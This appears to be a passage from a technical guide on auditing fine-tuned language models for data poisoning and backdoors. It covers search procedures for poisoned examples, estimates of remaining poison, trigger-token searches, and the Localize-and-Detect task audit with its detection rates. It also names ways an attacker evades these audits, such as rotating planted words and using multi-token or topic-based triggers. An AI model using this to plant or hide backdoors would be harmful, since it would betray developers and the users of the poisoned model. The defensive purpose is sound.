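A single confirmed example gives the developer a source, some wording and a bad behavior to search for.

1. Retrieve everything from the same account, website or upload batch, and anything that the same model generated.
2. Search the whole dataset for unusual phrases from the prompt and the response separately, since the attacker may have varied only one of them.
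3. Replace names, numbers and products with blanks and search for the remaining template. For example, "I switched from A to B and never looked back" would match reviews of many different products.
4. Find the example's nearest neighbors in a text encoder, which can catch paraphrases.
5. Give the trained model the confirmed prompt. If it responds badly, use that output to rank the remaining examples by influence.
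6. Review the matches, and repeat the search with each newly confirmed example until a round finds nothing new.

The developer should also run each search on trusted data, because a template that often appears there will flag many clean examples. Template searches find few poisoned examples when each one is different, as with the errors in Poison Fountain's output.

Two searches together can give a rough estimate of how much poison remains. If one finds $n_1$ poisoned examples, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

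$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a source search finds 120 poisoned examples, a template search finds 100, and 60 appear in both. The estimated total is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200. The searches have found 160 different examples, so about 40 remain. This formula assumes that the searches are independent. In practice, both tend to find the same obvious examples, which makes the estimate too low, and both may be unable to find poison from a separate attack.

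### Testing the retrained model

The developer should first test for the known behavior by putting the confirmed trigger into new prompts. If none of $n$ independent prompts produces the behavior, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. With 300 prompts, this limit is about 1%. It applies only to prompts like those tested.

Related triggers need testing too. Hughes and colleagues trained one model on several phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and the backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

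The developer should also run the tests on a reference model trained only on trusted data. The reference should learn the same tasks, so that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning aren't mistaken for tampering. When Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with references like this, average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5%. On TruthfulQA, one of the four, some backdoored models differed from the reference by up to 10%. Attacks on refusal lowered the TruthfulQA score, and attacks on tone raised it. An unexpected change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

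### Searching for an unknown trigger

The remaining poison may come from an attack the developer doesn't know about. Draganov and colleagues recommended auditing the trained model because data filters missed the preferences they had planted. *ToxScreen* tests how well such an audit can work when the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data, trigger or clean reference model.

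The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The backdoors make the models stop refusing requests, label harmful requests as safe, respond negatively, or criticize a particular person.

The best method for finding the trigger was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens (words or word fragments) into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based methods never found the trigger. They produced generic strings that made the model misbehave whether or not it had a backdoor.

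These figures overstate what a real auditor could expect, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list and inserted every token in the position used in training. An auditor could search a model's full vocabulary for single-token triggers, but two-token triggers are much harder to search for because 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs. A trigger defined by a topic or style may not correspond to any short string.

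A high rank is also weak evidence if the model misbehaves easily. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label. Hughes and colleagues reduced such false alarms by measuring how sensitive the link between the model's parameters and its refusals is to changes in the input. Planted triggers lowered this sensitivity more than most other tokens. Keeping only tokens that lowered it to 80% of normal or less removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. But the paper's method section sets the cutoff at 70%, so an auditor can't assume either value will suit a new model.

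### Searching for a poisoned task

Some attacks have no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits models that insert planted content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor needs access to the model from before fine-tuning and a list of tasks the attacker might have chosen, but not the weights of either model.

1. Give both models the same prompts and partial responses for each of 141 tasks, and measure how much their predictions for the next token differ.
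2. Select the three tasks with the largest average difference.
3. Collect 90 responses per task from each model.
4. Flag the fine-tuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses to a task and in none of the original model's.

Sun and colleagues trained each poisoned model on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They counted an attack as successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses to the target task.

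| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama, all attacks | Correct task for 56 of 108 |
| Llama, successful attacks | Correct task for 45 of 53 |
| Llama, weaker attacks | Correct task for 11 of 55 |
| Qwen, all attacks | Correct task for 61 of 108 |
| Llama, test prompts reworded | Correct task for 34 of 108 |
| Llama, target task missing from the list | 100 of 108 passed as clean |
| Clean models | 1 of 30 flagged |

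The audit raises few false alarms, so a flag is useful, but the developer still has to read the repeated content. The one false alarm among the 30 clean models came from the ordinary phrase "make sure". An attacker can evade the audit by varying the planted words. In one test, an attack rotated among five names for its target, so no single name appeared often enough to trigger the alarm, and the attack still succeeded in more than 60% of responses.

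Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct triggers from the training data a model leaks. It flagged none of 18 models whose poison had no trigger, although the leaked text contained fragments of the planted content.

The low detection rate for weaker attacks matters after a partial cleanup, because the remaining poison may produce only a weak effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the retrained model still inserts planted content on one of the listed tasks, and the audit finds nothing. If the attack would be strong, the audit misses about 15% of such cases, and the chance falls to

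$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.15}{0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.97} \approx 6\%$$

If the attack would be weak, the audit misses about 80% of such cases, and the chance falls only to about 26%.
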